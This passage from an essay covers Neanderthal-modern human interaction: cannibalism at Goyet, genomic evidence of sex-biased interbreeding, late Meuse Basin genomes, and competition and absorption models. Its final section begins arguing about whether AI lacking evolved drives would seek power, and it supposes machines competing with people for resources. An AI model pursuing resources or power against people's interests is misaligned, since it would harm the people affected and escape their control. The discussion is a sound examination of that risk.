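The people at El Sidrón were also eaten, but Cosnefroy and colleagues interpret that as cannibalism within the group. Cannibalism alone therefore does not prove hostility to outsiders. The case for hostility at Goyet depends on the victims' foreign origin and on who was missing among them. Goyet remains the best evidence of conflict between Neanderthal groups.

Modern humans have often behaved in similar ways. According to Cosnefroy and colleagues, cannibalism of outsiders among recent peoples typically goes with warfare, and attacks on the weaker members of rival groups are well documented from the Neolithic onwards. Violence towards outsiders and care for vulnerable relatives may both be older than either species. Chimpanzees kill and sometimes eat members of neighbouring communities, usually in conflicts over territory or food. One wild chimpanzee mother also kept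 a severely disabled infant alive for 23 months with her elder daughter's help, and the infant died after the daughter stopped helping.

The care and the violence in this inheritance are connected, because a parent who will do anything for a hungry child has a reason to take food from strangers. Neanderthals and modern humans seem to have shared this attachment to their own kin, but like the two families at the well, they cared about different children. Such similar drives could lead to marriage between groups or to raids, so the fact that both populations had them isn't a reason to expect peace.

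## Interbreeding: what genomes show about who mated with whom

Some Neanderthals also had children with modern humans, as the DNA of people alive today shows. Roughly 2% of the DNA of people with ancestry outside Africa comes from Neanderthals; Sümer and colleagues, in *Earliest modern human genomes constrain timing of Neanderthal admixture*, put it at 2–3%. According to Hawks, in *Tracing the wave of Neanderthal-modern interactions*, people south of the Sahara have only a trace, which reached them through thousands of years of migration between Africa and Eurasia. Geneticists can use this DNA to work out roughly when and where the two populations mixed. They also have some evidence about which parent came from which population, but they know much less about the circumstances in which the parents mated.

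### The main episode

A child with one Neanderthal parent has a full set of Neanderthal chromosomes next to a modern human set. When that child has children, its body cuts up the two sets and joins pieces of each into a new one, so the Neanderthal stretches get shorter in every generation. After $t$ generations their average length is roughly

$$L \approx \frac{100}{t}\ \text{centimorgans},$$

where a centimorgan is a length of chromosome with about a 1% chance of a cut per generation. Someone who lived 80 generations after the mixing would have stretches of about 1.25 centimorgans. In living people, more than 1,500 generations on, the average is under 0.07, and such short pieces are hard to detect and measure. Very old genomes therefore give much better dates.

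Sümer and colleagues sequenced DNA from six people who lived about 45,000 years ago at Ranis in Germany, and from a skull of similar age from Zlatý kůň in Czechia. From the length of the stretches of Neanderthal DNA, they estimated that the interbreeding happened 56 to 98 generations before these people lived. Assuming 29 years per generation and adding the radiocarbon age of the best-preserved Ranis individual, they dated it to between 45,000 and 49,000 years ago.

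The Ranis people left no known descendants, but many of their stretches of Neanderthal DNA begin and end at the same points as those of living people. Two populations are unlikely to share such boundaries unless they inherited them from the same ancestors, so the team concludes that everyone outside Africa whose genome has been sequenced got Neanderthal DNA from one shared episode of interbreeding. It also infers that modern humans outside Africa before about 50,000 years ago belonged to other populations. That would include the first modern humans at Üçağızlı II.

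Iasi, Chintalapati and colleagues (2024), in *Neanderthal ancestry through time*, reached a similar answer with a different method. They catalogued the stretches of Neanderthal DNA in more than 300 genomes from the past 50,000 years, 59 of them ancient, and traced the vast majority to one period of interbreeding. Science News' *Neandertal genes in people today came from hook-ups around 47,000 years ago* puts that period between 50,500 and 43,500 years ago.

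The number of Neanderthals involved was probably small. Johannes Krause, one of Sümer's co-authors, estimated that about 200 Neanderthals mixed into a modern human population of about 5,000 over perhaps several centuries, according to Gizmodo's *Prehistoric Hookups*. The 5,000 is an effective population size, which is roughly the number of people who had children. Two hundred in 5,200 is just under 4%, somewhat more than the share of Neanderthal DNA people carry now, which is about right if natural selection later removed some of it.

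Modern humans mixed with Neanderthals again after the shared episode. A man from Ust'-Ishim in Siberia had additional Neanderthal ancestors 30 to 50 generations before him. People from Bacho Kiro in Bulgaria and Oase in Romania had Neanderthal ancestors within about 20 generations, and the Oase individual had more than twice as much Neanderthal ancestry as anyone alive today. The Ranis people had no such recent ancestors, although they too lived in Europe while Neanderthals were still there. All of these early groups contributed little or nothing to later populations, so living people's DNA is an incomplete record of how often the two species had children together.

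### Modern human DNA in Neanderthals

Much earlier, DNA had also passed from modern humans to Neanderthals. About 250,000 years ago some modern humans left Africa and had children with Neanderthals, and those children's descendants lived among Neanderthals. Hawks estimates that modern humans contributed around 6% of the Neanderthal genome, close to the 5% in Reich's preprint. The modern humans' mitochondrial DNA and Y chromosomes completely replaced the Neanderthals' own.

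Geneticists can sometimes trace a single gene from one population to another. *The evolutionary history of human spindle genes includes back-and-forth gene flow* reports that some Neanderthals, including one from Chagyrskaya Cave, got a version of the gene *KNL1* from modern humans less than 265,000 years ago. IFLScience's *Humans and Neanderthals Hooked Up Three Times* describes another wave of interbreeding about 120,000 to 100,000 years ago.

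### A contact zone across Eurasia

Neanderthal ancestry is nearly the same in Europe, Asia, Oceania and the Americas, so geneticists first supposed that modern humans interbred with Neanderthals in one small area of the Near East and then carried the DNA around the world. *Tracing the Neanderthal–Modern Human hybrid zone using paleogenomic data*, a preprint by Di Santo, Quilodrán and colleagues (2026), argues that the area was much larger.

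In more than 4,000 ancient genomes, Neanderthal ancestry rises slightly with distance from the Levant, both westward into Europe and eastward into Asia. A population that kept interbreeding as it spread would produce this pattern, because the people at the front descend mostly from those who were at the front before them. They inherit the earlier Neanderthal ancestry and add some from their new neighbours. Once the front passes beyond the last Neanderthals, the share should stop rising. Di Santo and colleagues used the places where it levels off to map an interbreeding zone from the Levant to Kashmir, north to the Volga and west to the Marne in France. The zone covers nearly all of the Neanderthals' known range. The exceptions include Iberia and the Altai mountains of Siberia, according to the Greek newspaper Ta Nea.

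Hawks finds the scenario consistent with the dates. A population growing by 2% to 4% per generation and advancing about 20 kilometres per generation would cover 4,000 to 6,000 kilometres in 7,000 years, fast enough to reach Bulgaria and Germany by the time of the earliest modern human remains there.

However, the gradient is faint, amounting to well under 1% of the genome from end to end, much less than the difference between individuals from the same place. Later migrations also disturbed it. Early farmers from southwest Asia, some of whose ancestors had little Neanderthal DNA, lowered the share across Europe by about half a percentage point, and their spread could leave a gradient of its own. Quilodrán and colleagues partly answered this concern in an earlier study, which found that Neanderthal ancestry in Europe already rose in the same direction before the farmers arrived. The evidence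 that the mixing extended beyond the Levant is fairly good, since the people of Oase and Bacho Kiro had recent Neanderthal ancestors in Europe, but the exact borders on the map are much less certain.

Although the zone was wide, Ta Nea reports that matings were probably rare, with only a few people on either side having mixed children.

### Why the X chromosome holds a clue

Living people have much less Neanderthal DNA on the X chromosome than on their autosomes, the 22 pairs of chromosomes that don't determine sex. *Integrating sex-bias into studies of archaic introgression on chromosome X* (Chevy, Huerta-Sánchez and Ramachandran, 2023) collected published estimates of Neanderthal and Denisovan DNA. The median ratio of autosomes to X was nearly 7 to 1, or about 5 to 1 without the estimates for Denisovans alone.

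Geneticists have offered several explanations for this. Genes on the Neanderthal X may have worked badly alongside modern human genes, especially in sons, who have no second X to compensate. Neanderthals may also have accumulated mildly harmful mutations, as small populations do, which natural selection then removed from the larger modern human population. Or the Neanderthal parents may mostly have been men, who have one X chromosome while women have two.

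In *Interbreeding between Neanderthals and modern humans was strongly sex biased*, Platt, Harris and Tishkoff (2026) tested these explanations on the earlier episode, when modern human DNA entered the Neanderthal population, where the explanations make different predictions.

| Explanation | Expected modern human DNA on the Neanderthal X |
| --- | --- |
| Incompatible genes | Less than on the autosomes, as in living people |
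| Harmful Neanderthal mutations | More than on the autosomes, mainly in functional DNA |
| Mostly Neanderthal fathers and modern human mothers | More than on the autosomes, including in DNA with no known function |

The team had three good-quality Neanderthal genomes, all from women known as the Altai, Chagyrskaya and Vindija individuals (Gamereactor, *Study suggests male Neanderthals more often mated with human females*). It compared them with genomes from 73 African women, whose little or no Neanderthal ancestry meant their DNA showed what modern human DNA looks like without the later mixing. On average, the Neanderthal X chromosomes had 62% more modern human DNA than the autosomes. For example, if the autosomes were 6% modern human, the X would be nearly 10%.

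*Cultural and social drivers of human genetic variation* (Platt and Tishkoff, 2026) reports that the excess was mainly between genes and was smaller in functional regions. This is the pattern expected from sex bias. If selection had been removing harmful Neanderthal genes, the excess should have been greatest where the genes are.

### How large an excess can one episode produce?

We can work out how much sex bias shows on the X by counting chromosomes. Suppose $N$ modern humans join a much larger population of $M$ Neanderthals, half of them women, and a fraction $f$ of the newcomers are women. Everyone has two copies of each autosome, so the newcomers' share of the autosomes is $N/M$. A woman has two X chromosomes and a man has one, so the newcomers bring $N(1+f)$ X chromosomes into a population with $1.5M$ of them. Dividing the X share by the autosome share gives

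$$\frac{N(1+f)/1.5M}{N/M} = \frac{2(1+f)}{3}.$$

If the newcomers include equal numbers of men and women, $f$ is one half and the ratio is 1. If every newcomer is a woman, the ratio is 4/3, an excess of 33%. If every newcomer is a man, the ratio is 2/3. The ratio then stays the same in later generations, apart from the effects of chance and natural selection.

The measured excess of 62% means a ratio of 1.62, well above the maximum of 1.33. Solving for $f$ gives 1.43, so 143% of the newcomers would have to be women. Neither a single arrival nor repeated arrivals of women can produce this excess, because each group brings in DNA at a ratio of at most 4/3. If the measurement is right, something must have kept raising the X share relative to the autosomes after the modern humans arrived.

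Platt and colleagues propose a lasting mate preference. Zimmer (2026), reporting on the study for the New York Times, describes a version in which Neanderthal men were strongly attracted to women with a modern human parent or grandparent. Such a preference would act again in each generation if it affected who had children.

Suppose that modern human ancestry is always a tenth higher among mothers than in the population as a whole, and a tenth lower among fathers. On the autosomes, which children get equally from both parents, the two effects cancel. But two thirds of the X chromosomes in each generation come from mothers, so the modern human share of the X rises by about 3% each generation. After six generations the ratio would rise from 1.33 to 1.62. The real effect would be slower and would fade, because a woman's overall ancestry gradually stops predicting what is on her X chromosomes.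 But a moderate bias can still push the ratio past the limit if it lasts.

Migration alone can also exceed the limit, but only with a more specific history. After the modern human women had joined, unmixed Neanderthal men would have to keep moving into the mixed bands. Since men bring fewer X chromosomes, they would dilute the modern human share of the autosomes faster than that of the X. If one father in ten were such an incomer, the ratio would rise from 1.33 to 1.62 in about 11 generations. This sequence of women moving first and men later fits poorly with the signs of patrilocality at Chagyrskaya and El Sidrón, although those sites are some 200,000 years younger. In their abstract, Platt and colleagues call mate preference "more parsimonious" than differences in male and female migration. That is a judgement about which model needs fewer special assumptions, and it doesn't rule out the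 migration models.

The same bias would help to explain why living people have so little Neanderthal DNA on the X, if modern human women had children with men of Neanderthal ancestry. Again, a single episode isn't enough, because even if all the Neanderthal parents were men, the X should have two thirds as much Neanderthal DNA as the autosomes, and it has only between a fifth and a seventh as much. The rest of the shortage must come from a lasting bias, natural selection, or both. In simulations by Chevy and colleagues, selection against mildly harmful mutations left the X with less archaic DNA than the autosomes whatever the sex of the incomers, and a male bias widened the gap. So even if Platt and colleagues are right about Neanderthals, selection may explain part of the shortage in modern humans.

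### Objections to the result

Three genomes are a small sample. They come from places as far apart as Siberia and Croatia, but they all inherited the results of the same early mixing, so they are not three independent tests of it. The X is also a single chromosome, and its makeup could have drifted substantially by chance in populations as small as the Neanderthals'. Platt acknowledges the shortage of good genomes in Scientific American's *Neanderthal and human interbreeding tended to follow a specific pattern*.

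Benjamin Peter, a population geneticist at the Max Planck Institute for Evolutionary Anthropology, called the argument "very clever" but told Zimmer that the statistical methods themselves might produce the pattern. The calculation above makes this worry more serious, because simple migration can't explain an excess this large. A single arrival could explain a 20% excess if four in five of the newcomers were women. The larger excess is either an important discovery or a sign that something is wrong with the measurement. More high-quality genomes would help to settle which, especially genomes from Neanderthals less closely related to the first three.

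Ara's *Are you sure Neanderthals had sex with modern humans?* (2026) suggests that hybrid sons of Neanderthal mothers may have been less likely to survive or have children than hybrid sons of modern human mothers. Crosses between related species can produce fertile daughters and sterile sons, as they do in lions and tigers. Losing the sons of Neanderthal mothers would remove Neanderthal X chromosomes from the mixed families without any mate preference. Comparing functional DNA with other DNA couldn't detect this, because it would remove whole people rather than particular genes. But losses in the first generation alone are subject to the same limit, because nobody can inherit more than one modern human X along with each modern human set of autosomes. The losses would have to continue among the hybrids' descendants for several generations.

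Ara also points to the modern human Y chromosomes found in later Neanderthal men, so at least some modern human men fathered sons whose male line continued among Neanderthals. If the mothers were Neanderthals, those sons were fertile, which counts against the idea that such sons always failed to reproduce. The mothers could also have been modern humans who joined the same band, but the bias had exceptions in either case.

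The result bears on one scenario in Reich's preprint, in which men of the modern human line stayed in their groups and archaic women kept joining them, until archaic DNA had replaced about 95% of the genome. Incoming women replace the X faster than the autosomes, so by the same counting, the modern human share of the X would have fallen below 2% while that of the autosomes fell to 5%. Platt and colleagues found the opposite, a larger modern human share on the X than on the autosomes, so if their measurement holds, this scenario is probably wrong.

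Hawks accepts the excess but doubts that one mating preference could have held across such a large area, or reappeared in a similar form 200,000 years later. He suggests that the expanding modern humans organised themselves around maternal kin and brought in local men as husbands. Such marriages could have secured land rights and alliances with the local people. Geneticists more often find that the men came from the expanding population, as with the Bronze Age migrations into Europe and the Vikings in Ireland, though the settlement of Polynesia is a known exception. Hawks's idea fits the later episode better than the earlier one, in which the mixed children's descendants were Neanderthals. It is also hard to test, because nobody has family data for early modern humans like the data from Chagyrskaya for Neanderthals.

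### Preference, exchange or force

In a genetic model, "mate preference" is a number that makes some pairings more frequent than others. It takes the same value whether the women chose the men, the men chose the women, families arranged the marriages, or men took the women by force. Ignacio Martín Lerma, a prehistorian at the University of Murcia, similarly describes the findings as inferences from population models "rather than direct evidence of specific behaviors" in comments published by Science Media Centre Spain (2026).

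April Nowell, the archaeologist who commented on Üçağızlı II, told Zimmer that raids for women were possible but that nothing in the archaeological record supports them. She thinks women's choices are a more likely explanation, because females are the choosier sex in most species. Neither argument is strong. Hardly any sites from 250,000 years ago survive, so the lack of evidence for raids means little. The butchered women at Goyet also suggest that some late Neanderthals attacked women from elsewhere, though the victims were probably Neanderthals too. And a pattern across species doesn't show how much choice a woman had in a band of 20 people, where her relatives may have decided for her.

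The genetic pattern limits what raiding could explain. If Neanderthal men captured modern human women, the captives would have brought in X chromosomes at a ratio of at most 4/3. To reach 1.62, the women's daughters and granddaughters, who were born in the band, would have to keep having more than their share of the children, which the capture itself doesn't explain. Raiding also doesn't easily explain the later episode, when the mixed children's descendants lived among modern humans, because Neanderthal men who carried women off would have been taking the children away too. For the children to grow up with the mother's people, the father must have joined her group, or met or assaulted her and left, or she must have gone home.

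Mate choice may also have changed after the first contact. Killgrove notes in *Humans and Neanderthals interbred* that anthropologists and evolutionary biologists find mate choice is partly learned, so a girl with a modern human mother who grew up among Neanderthals may have found Neanderthal men normal. This would help keep mixed families going, but it wouldn't by itself explain why she had more children than other women. Platt told Killgrove that researchers are "a long way from knowing" what caused the bias.

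### What similarity made possible

Because they had a common ancestor, Neanderthals and modern humans could do at least three things together that unrelated intelligent beings could not: recognise each other as mates, have fertile children, and raise them. The DNA evidence supports each of these to a different degree.

The strongest evidence is for fertility. Neanderthal DNA has passed through more than 1,500 generations to reach living people, so the hybrid ancestors who passed it on were all fertile. But several long regions of living people's autosomes have almost no Neanderthal DNA. Sümer and colleagues found that most of these gaps had formed within about 80 generations of the mixing, which suggests strong selection against some Neanderthal genes. Hawks still considers the X chromosome result the strongest genetic evidence so far that Neanderthals and modern humans were one biological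 species, because populations becoming separate species should each have lost the other's X chromosome DNA.

The DNA shows that some members of each population treated members of the other as possible sexual partners, in more than one period and probably across thousands of kilometres. It doesn't show that they saw each other as the same kind of person, because people can have sex, including by force, with those they regard as enemies or inferiors. The estimate of about 200 Neanderthals, if roughly right, suggests that such matings were unusual.

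The best genetic evidence of a social bond is that hybrid children were raised. A human child needs years of feeding, so somebody cared for every hybrid who lived to have children. The DNA they passed on shows that their descendants lived among Neanderthals after the early episode and among modern humans after the main one. Geneticists have found no recent modern human DNA in the late Neanderthals they have tested. Ara concludes that the children were "cared for, accepted, and loved". Care is nearly certain. Acceptance is likely, since they found partners in the group and had children of their own, although a group can take in a child and still give it a low rank. It is reasonable to guess that at least their mothers loved them.

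Archaeologists can't yet add much to this. Live Science's *Neanderthal DNA still survives in our human family tree* notes that no site shows the two populations living together. Hybrid children could have tied neighbouring bands together, as the baby did for the two families at the well, but only if both sides of the family stayed in touch. If the father's band moved on or never knew about the child, the child belonged only to its mother's group, and the father's band had no more reason than before to share its hunting grounds.

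## The last Neanderthals of the Meuse Basin: shared needs and competition

Neanderthals in what are now Belgium and France were among the last of their kind, and modern humans may have been their neighbours for thousands of years. If the two populations interbred there, the Neanderthals' DNA could show it. Bossoms Mesa, Essel and colleagues (2026), in *Genetic diversity of late Neanderthals in northwestern Europe*, recovered DNA from 27 Neanderthal remains at ten sites, most of them in the basin of the river Meuse. All the remains are less than about 52,500 years old, and they come from at least 11 people, according to Nature Asia's *The genetic diversity of the last northwestern Neanderthals* (2026). One of them, a woman who lived about 45,000 years ago and whose bones were found at Goyet, provided the fifth high-quality Neanderthal genome so far.

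### A population in good genetic health

Genomes from Chagyrskaya and elsewhere in Siberia had suggested that inbreeding contributed to the Neanderthals' extinction, but the Meuse genomes are evidence against this, at least in the west. The team found almost no mating between first cousins or closer relatives, according to BBC Science Focus' *The Neanderthal extinction mystery just got even stranger*. Most of these Neanderthals were more closely related to one another than to late Neanderthals elsewhere in Europe, and the researchers think they lived in larger or better-connected groups than the Siberian ones. But some carried DNA from a much older Neanderthal lineage, and the population had split into at least four groups, apparently during warm spells when numbers may have grown (Live Science's *Some of the last surviving Neanderthals were remarkably diverse*).

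The team also looked at genetic load, the mildly harmful mutations that small populations tend to build up. If the load keeps rising, people may become less healthy or have fewer children. All Neanderthals had low genetic diversity, but when the team compared genomes from different periods, they found no increase in load over time.

This result shouldn't be stretched too far, because the best genome probably doesn't belong to a local woman. *No signs of genetic poverty among the last Neandertals of North-Western Europe* (Institute of Natural Sciences, 2026) shows a piece of her thigh bone, and Cosnefroy and colleagues found signs of butchery on all nine leg bones from Goyet whose sulphur had been measured. So she was almost certainly one of the victims, and she probably came from another region. Her genome is good evidence that some Neanderthals of her time were not inbred, but nobody knows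 where her home was.

The Goyet woman may also have died before the population collapsed. Fotiadou, Pedersen and colleagues (2026), in *Archaeogenetic insights into the demographic history of Late Neanderthals*, estimated population size from mitochondrial DNA and found a rapid fall that began about 44,500 years ago and reached its lowest point about 42,000 years ago. Cosimo Posth, a co-author, thinks that low diversity and the isolation of small remnant groups may have contributed to the extinction (Heidelberg Academy of Sciences and Humanities' *Late Neanderthals in Europe originated from a single population*). The two studies are compatible if the collapse came after her death and was too quick for inbreeding to be a cause. But the estimate of the collapse relies on a single stretch of DNA, and more complete genomes from the Neanderthals' last 3,000 years could overturn it.

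### One-way gene flow

None of the Meuse genomes showed recent modern human DNA, though Neanderthals already had some from mixing about 250,000 years ago. Modern humans were in northwestern Europe from around 47,000 years ago, and the Neanderthals disappeared about 40,000 years ago, so the two could have overlapped for about 7,000 years, or some 280 generations of 25 years each.

The sample of 11 Neanderthals makes frequent mixing with modern humans unlikely but can't rule out occasional mixing. If one Neanderthal in four had a detectable modern human ancestor, the chance of missing all of them in a sample of 11 would be only 4%, but if one in 20 did, it would be 57%. The two populations may also have lived far apart. Archaeologists have found no modern human tool industry in Belgium that is clearly as old as the Goyet Neanderthals, and the nearest known modern humans of that time were the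 Ranis people, far to the east.

Early modern humans at Oase and Bacho Kiro had recent Neanderthal ancestors, but Bossoms Mesa told Live Science that there is not "a single confirmed example" of a Neanderthal with a recent modern human ancestor. Chris Stringer, who disputed the mixed burials at Tinshemet, thinks the pattern supports his view that late Neanderthals "were losing fertile individuals" to modern human groups. If a woman left her band to live with modern humans, the band also lost any children she would have had. A band of 20 may have had only four or five women of child-bearing age, so losing a few could have threatened its survival.

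However, if a Neanderthal man had a child with a modern human woman and then went home, his DNA entered her group but his band lost nobody. This is a serious gap in Stringer's argument, because the evidence of sex bias suggests that the Neanderthal parents were mostly men. Even men who left for good were a smaller loss to their band than women, since a few men can father all of a band's children. Geneticists have found no Neanderthal mitochondrial DNA in living people, which also fits with few Neanderthal women having joined modern human groups, though rare maternal lines often die out by chance.

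Carles Lalueza-Fox, who led the El Sidrón study, thinks the explanation may be social: modern humans accepted mixed children but Neanderthals, for some reason, did not. He also mentions possible genetic problems, such as a difference in a blood-cell gene that might have caused hybrid women to miscarry. But modern human DNA had spread among Neanderthals in the earlier episode, so if a genetic barrier existed, it wasn't complete. The Institute of Natural Sciences suggests that most of the mixing happened outside northwestern Europe. The 11 people from the Meuse sites are the wrong sample for choosing between these explanations. A better one would be late Neanderthals from places where modern humans of the same date had recent Neanderthal ancestors, such as Bulgaria and Romania.

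### Why similar needs can sharpen competition

In *On the Origin of Species* (1859), Charles Darwin argued that the struggle for existence is usually hardest between the most similar forms. Members of one species compete most with each other because they live in the same places, eat the same food and face the same dangers, and closely related species compete nearly as hard. One of his examples was a small Asian cockroach that had driven out its larger relative in Russia. Ecologists now speak of competitive exclusion, the principle that two species with exactly the same requirements can't live together indefinitely. *Neanderthal coexistence with Homo sapiens in Europe* adds that competitors can coexist if food supplies and differences between their niches allow it.

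The diets at Goyet fit Darwin's description. *Stable isotopes reveal patterns of diet and mobility in the last Neandertals* compares Neanderthals from the cave with two modern humans from the same site, who lived thousands of years later. Chemical traces in their bones show that both populations relied mainly on mammoth and reindeer, each of which supplied 25–30% of the modern humans' meat protein. Except for one Neanderthal from nearby Spy, their diets were more like each other's than like those of wolves, lions or any other meat-eater. Banks, d'Errico and colleagues (2008) combined data from archaeological sites across Europe with climate simulations in *Neanderthal Extinction by Competitive Exclusion*, and also concluded that Neanderthals and modern humans exploited similar niches.

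We can work out what follows from such overlap with the Lotka–Volterra model, which Alfred Lotka and Vito Volterra developed in the 1920s. Let $N_1$ be the number of Neanderthals in a region and $N_2$ the number of modern humans. Then

$$\frac{dN_1}{dt}=r_1N_1\left(1-\frac{N_1+\alpha N_2}{K_1}\right),\qquad \frac{dN_2}{dt}=r_2N_2\left(1-\frac{N_2+\alpha N_1}{K_2}\right).$$

The carrying capacities $K_1$ and $K_2$ are the numbers of each population that the region could support if the other were absent. The growth rates $r_1$ and $r_2$ describe how fast each population grows when it is small and alone. The niche overlap $\alpha$ ranges from 0 to 1. If it is 0.5, two modern humans use up as much of what Neanderthals need as one additional Neanderthal would.

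Suppose the region could support 800 Neanderthals or 1,000 modern humans, with an overlap of 0.5. The populations stop changing when $N_1+0.5N_2=800$ and $N_2+0.5N_1=1{,}000$. The solution is 400 Neanderthals and 800 modern humans, so both persist.

If the overlap rises to 0.9, a modern human population of 1,000 uses as much of the Neanderthals' food as 900 Neanderthals would. The region can support only 800 Neanderthals, so their population keeps shrinking, however small it gets, until they die out. The table also includes a case in which the two populations are equally good at living in the region.

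| Niche overlap | Capacities of 800 and 1,000 | Capacities of 1,000 each |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.5 | 400 Neanderthals, 800 modern humans | 667 of each |
| 0.9 | No Neanderthals, 1,000 modern humans | 526 of each |

In the right-hand column, a large overlap reduces each population to just over half its possible size, but neither dies out. Similar needs are not enough to cause an extinction in this model. The Neanderthals survive if $\alpha<K_1/K_2$, so the larger the overlap, the smaller the disadvantage they can survive. At an overlap of 0.5, they survive unless modern humans can live at more than twice their density. At 0.9, they die out if the density they can reach is more than 10% lower than that of modern humans.

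If the overlap is complete and the capacities are equal, any mixture of the two populations that adds up to the full capacity can last, so the equations don't predict a winner. Chance and migration then determine the outcome. In *A parsimonious neutral model suggests Neanderthal replacement was determined by migration*, modern humans need no advantage except a steady supply of migrants from Africa to replace Neanderthals.

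The real disadvantage may have been much larger than 10%. The isotope study cites estimates that modern humans lived at up to ten times the Neanderthals' density. If that reflects what each population could get from the same land, Neanderthals could have lasted only where the overlap was below 0.1, and the diets at Goyet suggest it was far higher. The study also reports indirect evidence of this pressure: horses began to feed where mammoths normally would, perhaps because modern humans were hunting mammoths more heavily. But the density estimates are uncertain, and modern humans may have reached high densities only after the Neanderthals had gone.

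In the model, with an overlap of 0.9 and capacities of 800 and 1,000, the last Neanderthals would decline at one eighth of their growth rate. If that growth rate was 2% to 4% per generation, the figure Hawks used for expanding modern humans, their numbers would halve every 3,500 to 7,000 years. That seems too slow to explain the whole disappearance, so either the disadvantage was larger or another factor contributed.

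Stringer's one-way loss could have helped. If a share $m$ of Neanderthals left in each generation, a population with no competitors would settle at

$$N_1=K_1\left(1-\frac{m}{r_1}\right).$$

When people leave a population, those who stay have more food and can raise more children, so a small loss has little effect if the population grows fast. But if it can grow by only 2% per generation, losing 1% of its members each generation eventually halves it, and losing 2% wipes it out. Competition also makes recovery harder. We don't know whether Neanderthals lost people at anything like this rate. The estimate that about 200 Neanderthals joined the ancestors of living people doesn't help, because it covers a single episode that probably happened outside Europe.

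Neither calculation involves hatred, fear or even contact. Hunters who never met could have ruined each other by killing off the game in the same valley in different seasons. People and machines could ruin each other in the same way if they needed the same land or electricity, whatever the machines' goals.

### The absorption model

Similarity also allows another outcome, in which one population dissolves into the other through marriage. Suppose that 1% of the parents in each generation come from outside. The original population's share of the ancestry shrinks to 99% after one generation and 98.01% after two. After $t$ generations it is

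$$(1-0.01)^t=0.99^t.$$

In 10,000 years, or 400 generations, the share falls to about 2%. The process would have been barely noticeable at the time, because in a band with ten parents, 1% means one outsider becomes a parent every 250 years.

The dilution model by Amadei and colleagues elaborates on this calculation. Newcomers arrive in waves 50 to 150 years apart, and each wave replaces a fraction $\chi$ of the people having children. After $j$ waves the Neanderthal share of the genes is $(1-\chi)^j$. If newcomers replace two of every 30 parents, 99% of people have only the modern human version of a given gene after about 77 waves, or roughly 8,000 to 12,000 years with a wave every 100 to 150 years. For replacement to take 10,000 to 30,000 years, the full range they consider, $\chi$ must be between about 0.8% and 8% per wave. The simple calculation's rate of 1% per generation is about 4%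 per century, which is within this range.

The arithmetic is sound, but it fits the Meuse Basin badly. If outsiders had supplied 1% of parents in each generation from 47,000 years ago, the Goyet woman, who lived 80 generations later, should have had about 55% modern human ancestry. At a tenth of that rate she should still have had almost 8%. Her genome shows no recent modern human ancestry. Amadei and colleagues acknowledge a similar problem with the Vindija Neanderthal from Croatia, who lived about 40,000 years ago. Steady dilution should have raised the modern human share over time, but they estimate hers at about 2%, less than that of the Altai Neanderthal, who lived some 80,000 years earlier.

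They reply that mixing was probably uneven. Some communities may have been cut off by geography or custom, and by 40,000 years ago anyone still recognisable as a Neanderthal would have belonged to one of these rare, isolated groups. This could be right, and Ana Marín-Arroyo of the University of Cantabria also suspects that the region was somewhat isolated from modern humans (Science Media Centre Spain's *The last Neanderthals in northwestern Europe had greater genetic diversity*). But if modern human populations were absorbing most Neanderthals, Europe should have been full of people with intermediate ancestry, and even the man from Oase, the most mixed early European known, was nowhere near half Neanderthal. Genomes from this period are few, so the intermediate people may be missing from the record, but the model is unconfirmed until some are found.

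The 2% in the simple calculation probably matches the roughly 2% of Neanderthal DNA in living people outside Africa only by coincidence, though Amadei and colleagues suggest that their process can explain this remnant. Living people got this DNA from modern humans who had taken in some Neanderthals before spreading across the world, rather than by descending from a Neanderthal population that modern humans gradually diluted.

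### Climate and small numbers

Accidents can more easily destroy a population that competition has already reduced. Vaesen, Scherjon and colleagues (2019), in *Inbreeding, Allee effects and stochasticity*, modelled three dangers of small numbers: inbreeding, trouble finding mates, and bad luck. They concluded that these might have been enough to cause extinction even if Neanderthals had matched modern humans in intelligence and culture. The Meuse genomes weaken the case for inbreeding in one region but don't bear on the other two dangers. If a band raises four children in a generation, for example, there is a one in eight chance that all four are the same sex.

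Climate probably mattered as well. Fotiadou and colleagues found that 20 of 22 late Neanderthals belonged to a single maternal lineage, which began to diversify about 65,000 years ago. They think an earlier cold period had emptied much of Europe, and that Neanderthals then spread again from a refuge in southwestern France. *Climate change in Europe between 90 and 50 kyr BP* raises the possibility that scattered groups became trapped in worsening areas, unable to reach better land or each other. Neanderthals had evidently recovered from one population collapse. When their numbers fell again after 44,500 years ago, modern humans were there to occupy the empty valleys, which could explain why Neanderthals did not recover a second time.

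### Whether absorption counts as survival

Amadei and colleagues describe the outcome of their model as assimilation "rather than a true extinction". Counting genes gives this description some support. If six billion people each carry 2% Neanderthal DNA, together they carry the equivalent of 120 million complete genomes, while estimates of the Neanderthal population at any one time run from about 5,000 to 70,000. But the copies are mostly duplicates, and according to Khan's *The other man*, geneticists can piece together about 30% of the Neanderthal genome from living people. Khan also objects that a population "is more than genes", and that the Neanderthals' history, culture and traditions vanished.

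Khan's objection is stronger if we ask what Neanderthals could have wanted. They didn't know about genomes, but they could care about their children, their companions and perhaps the customs of their band. A Neanderthal who joined modern humans and raised a family there may have got much of what mattered to them, even if the grandchildren lived differently. About 200 Neanderthals may have been in roughly this position, if they joined willingly, and their descendants are alive today.

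The same process was a loss for a band left behind. Its members would have watched relatives leave and had fewer people to hunt with, and their own line could still end. As far as geneticists can tell, the Neanderthals of the Meuse Basin had no part in the mixing that left Neanderthal DNA in living people, which probably took place in western Asia. They have no known descendants, though some of their relatives' DNA survived elsewhere.

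## The claim that machines without evolved drives will not seek power

If Neanderthals and modern humans were rivals because they were so alike, AI may seem less likely to become a rival, since it did not evolve and does not eat or have children. Several well-known scientists hold roughly this view, though they argue from evolution in general, not from Neanderthals.

### The argument from evolution

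The neuroscientist Anthony Zador and Yann LeCun, then chief AI scientist at Facebook, made this claim in *Don't Fear the Terminator*, a short article in Scientific American in September 2019. They think people fear an AI takeover because they confuse intelligence with the drive to dominate. The two went together among our often violent primate ancestors, for whom intelligence was a route to high rank and more offspring. But intelligence is a means of reaching goals and doesn't supply them, so it no more creates a wish to dominate than horns do. Animals have a survival instinct because natural selection built one into even the simplest nervous systems. AI systems never went through natural selection, so on this view their intelligence will serve whatever goals people set.

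Zador and LeCun support this with examples from other intelligent animals. Female Asian elephants live in cooperative groups without clear hierarchies, while the males often fight, because only the strongest can mate. Female orangutans don't seek dominance either, though males sometimes fight over them. Zador and LeCun conclude that dominance-seeking has more to do with testosterone than with intelligence.

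The animals show that a species can be clever without being domineering, but they are weaker evidence about machines. Male elephants fight because receptive females are scarce and the winner gets to mate, so the example leaves open how a machine would act when something useful to it is scarce.

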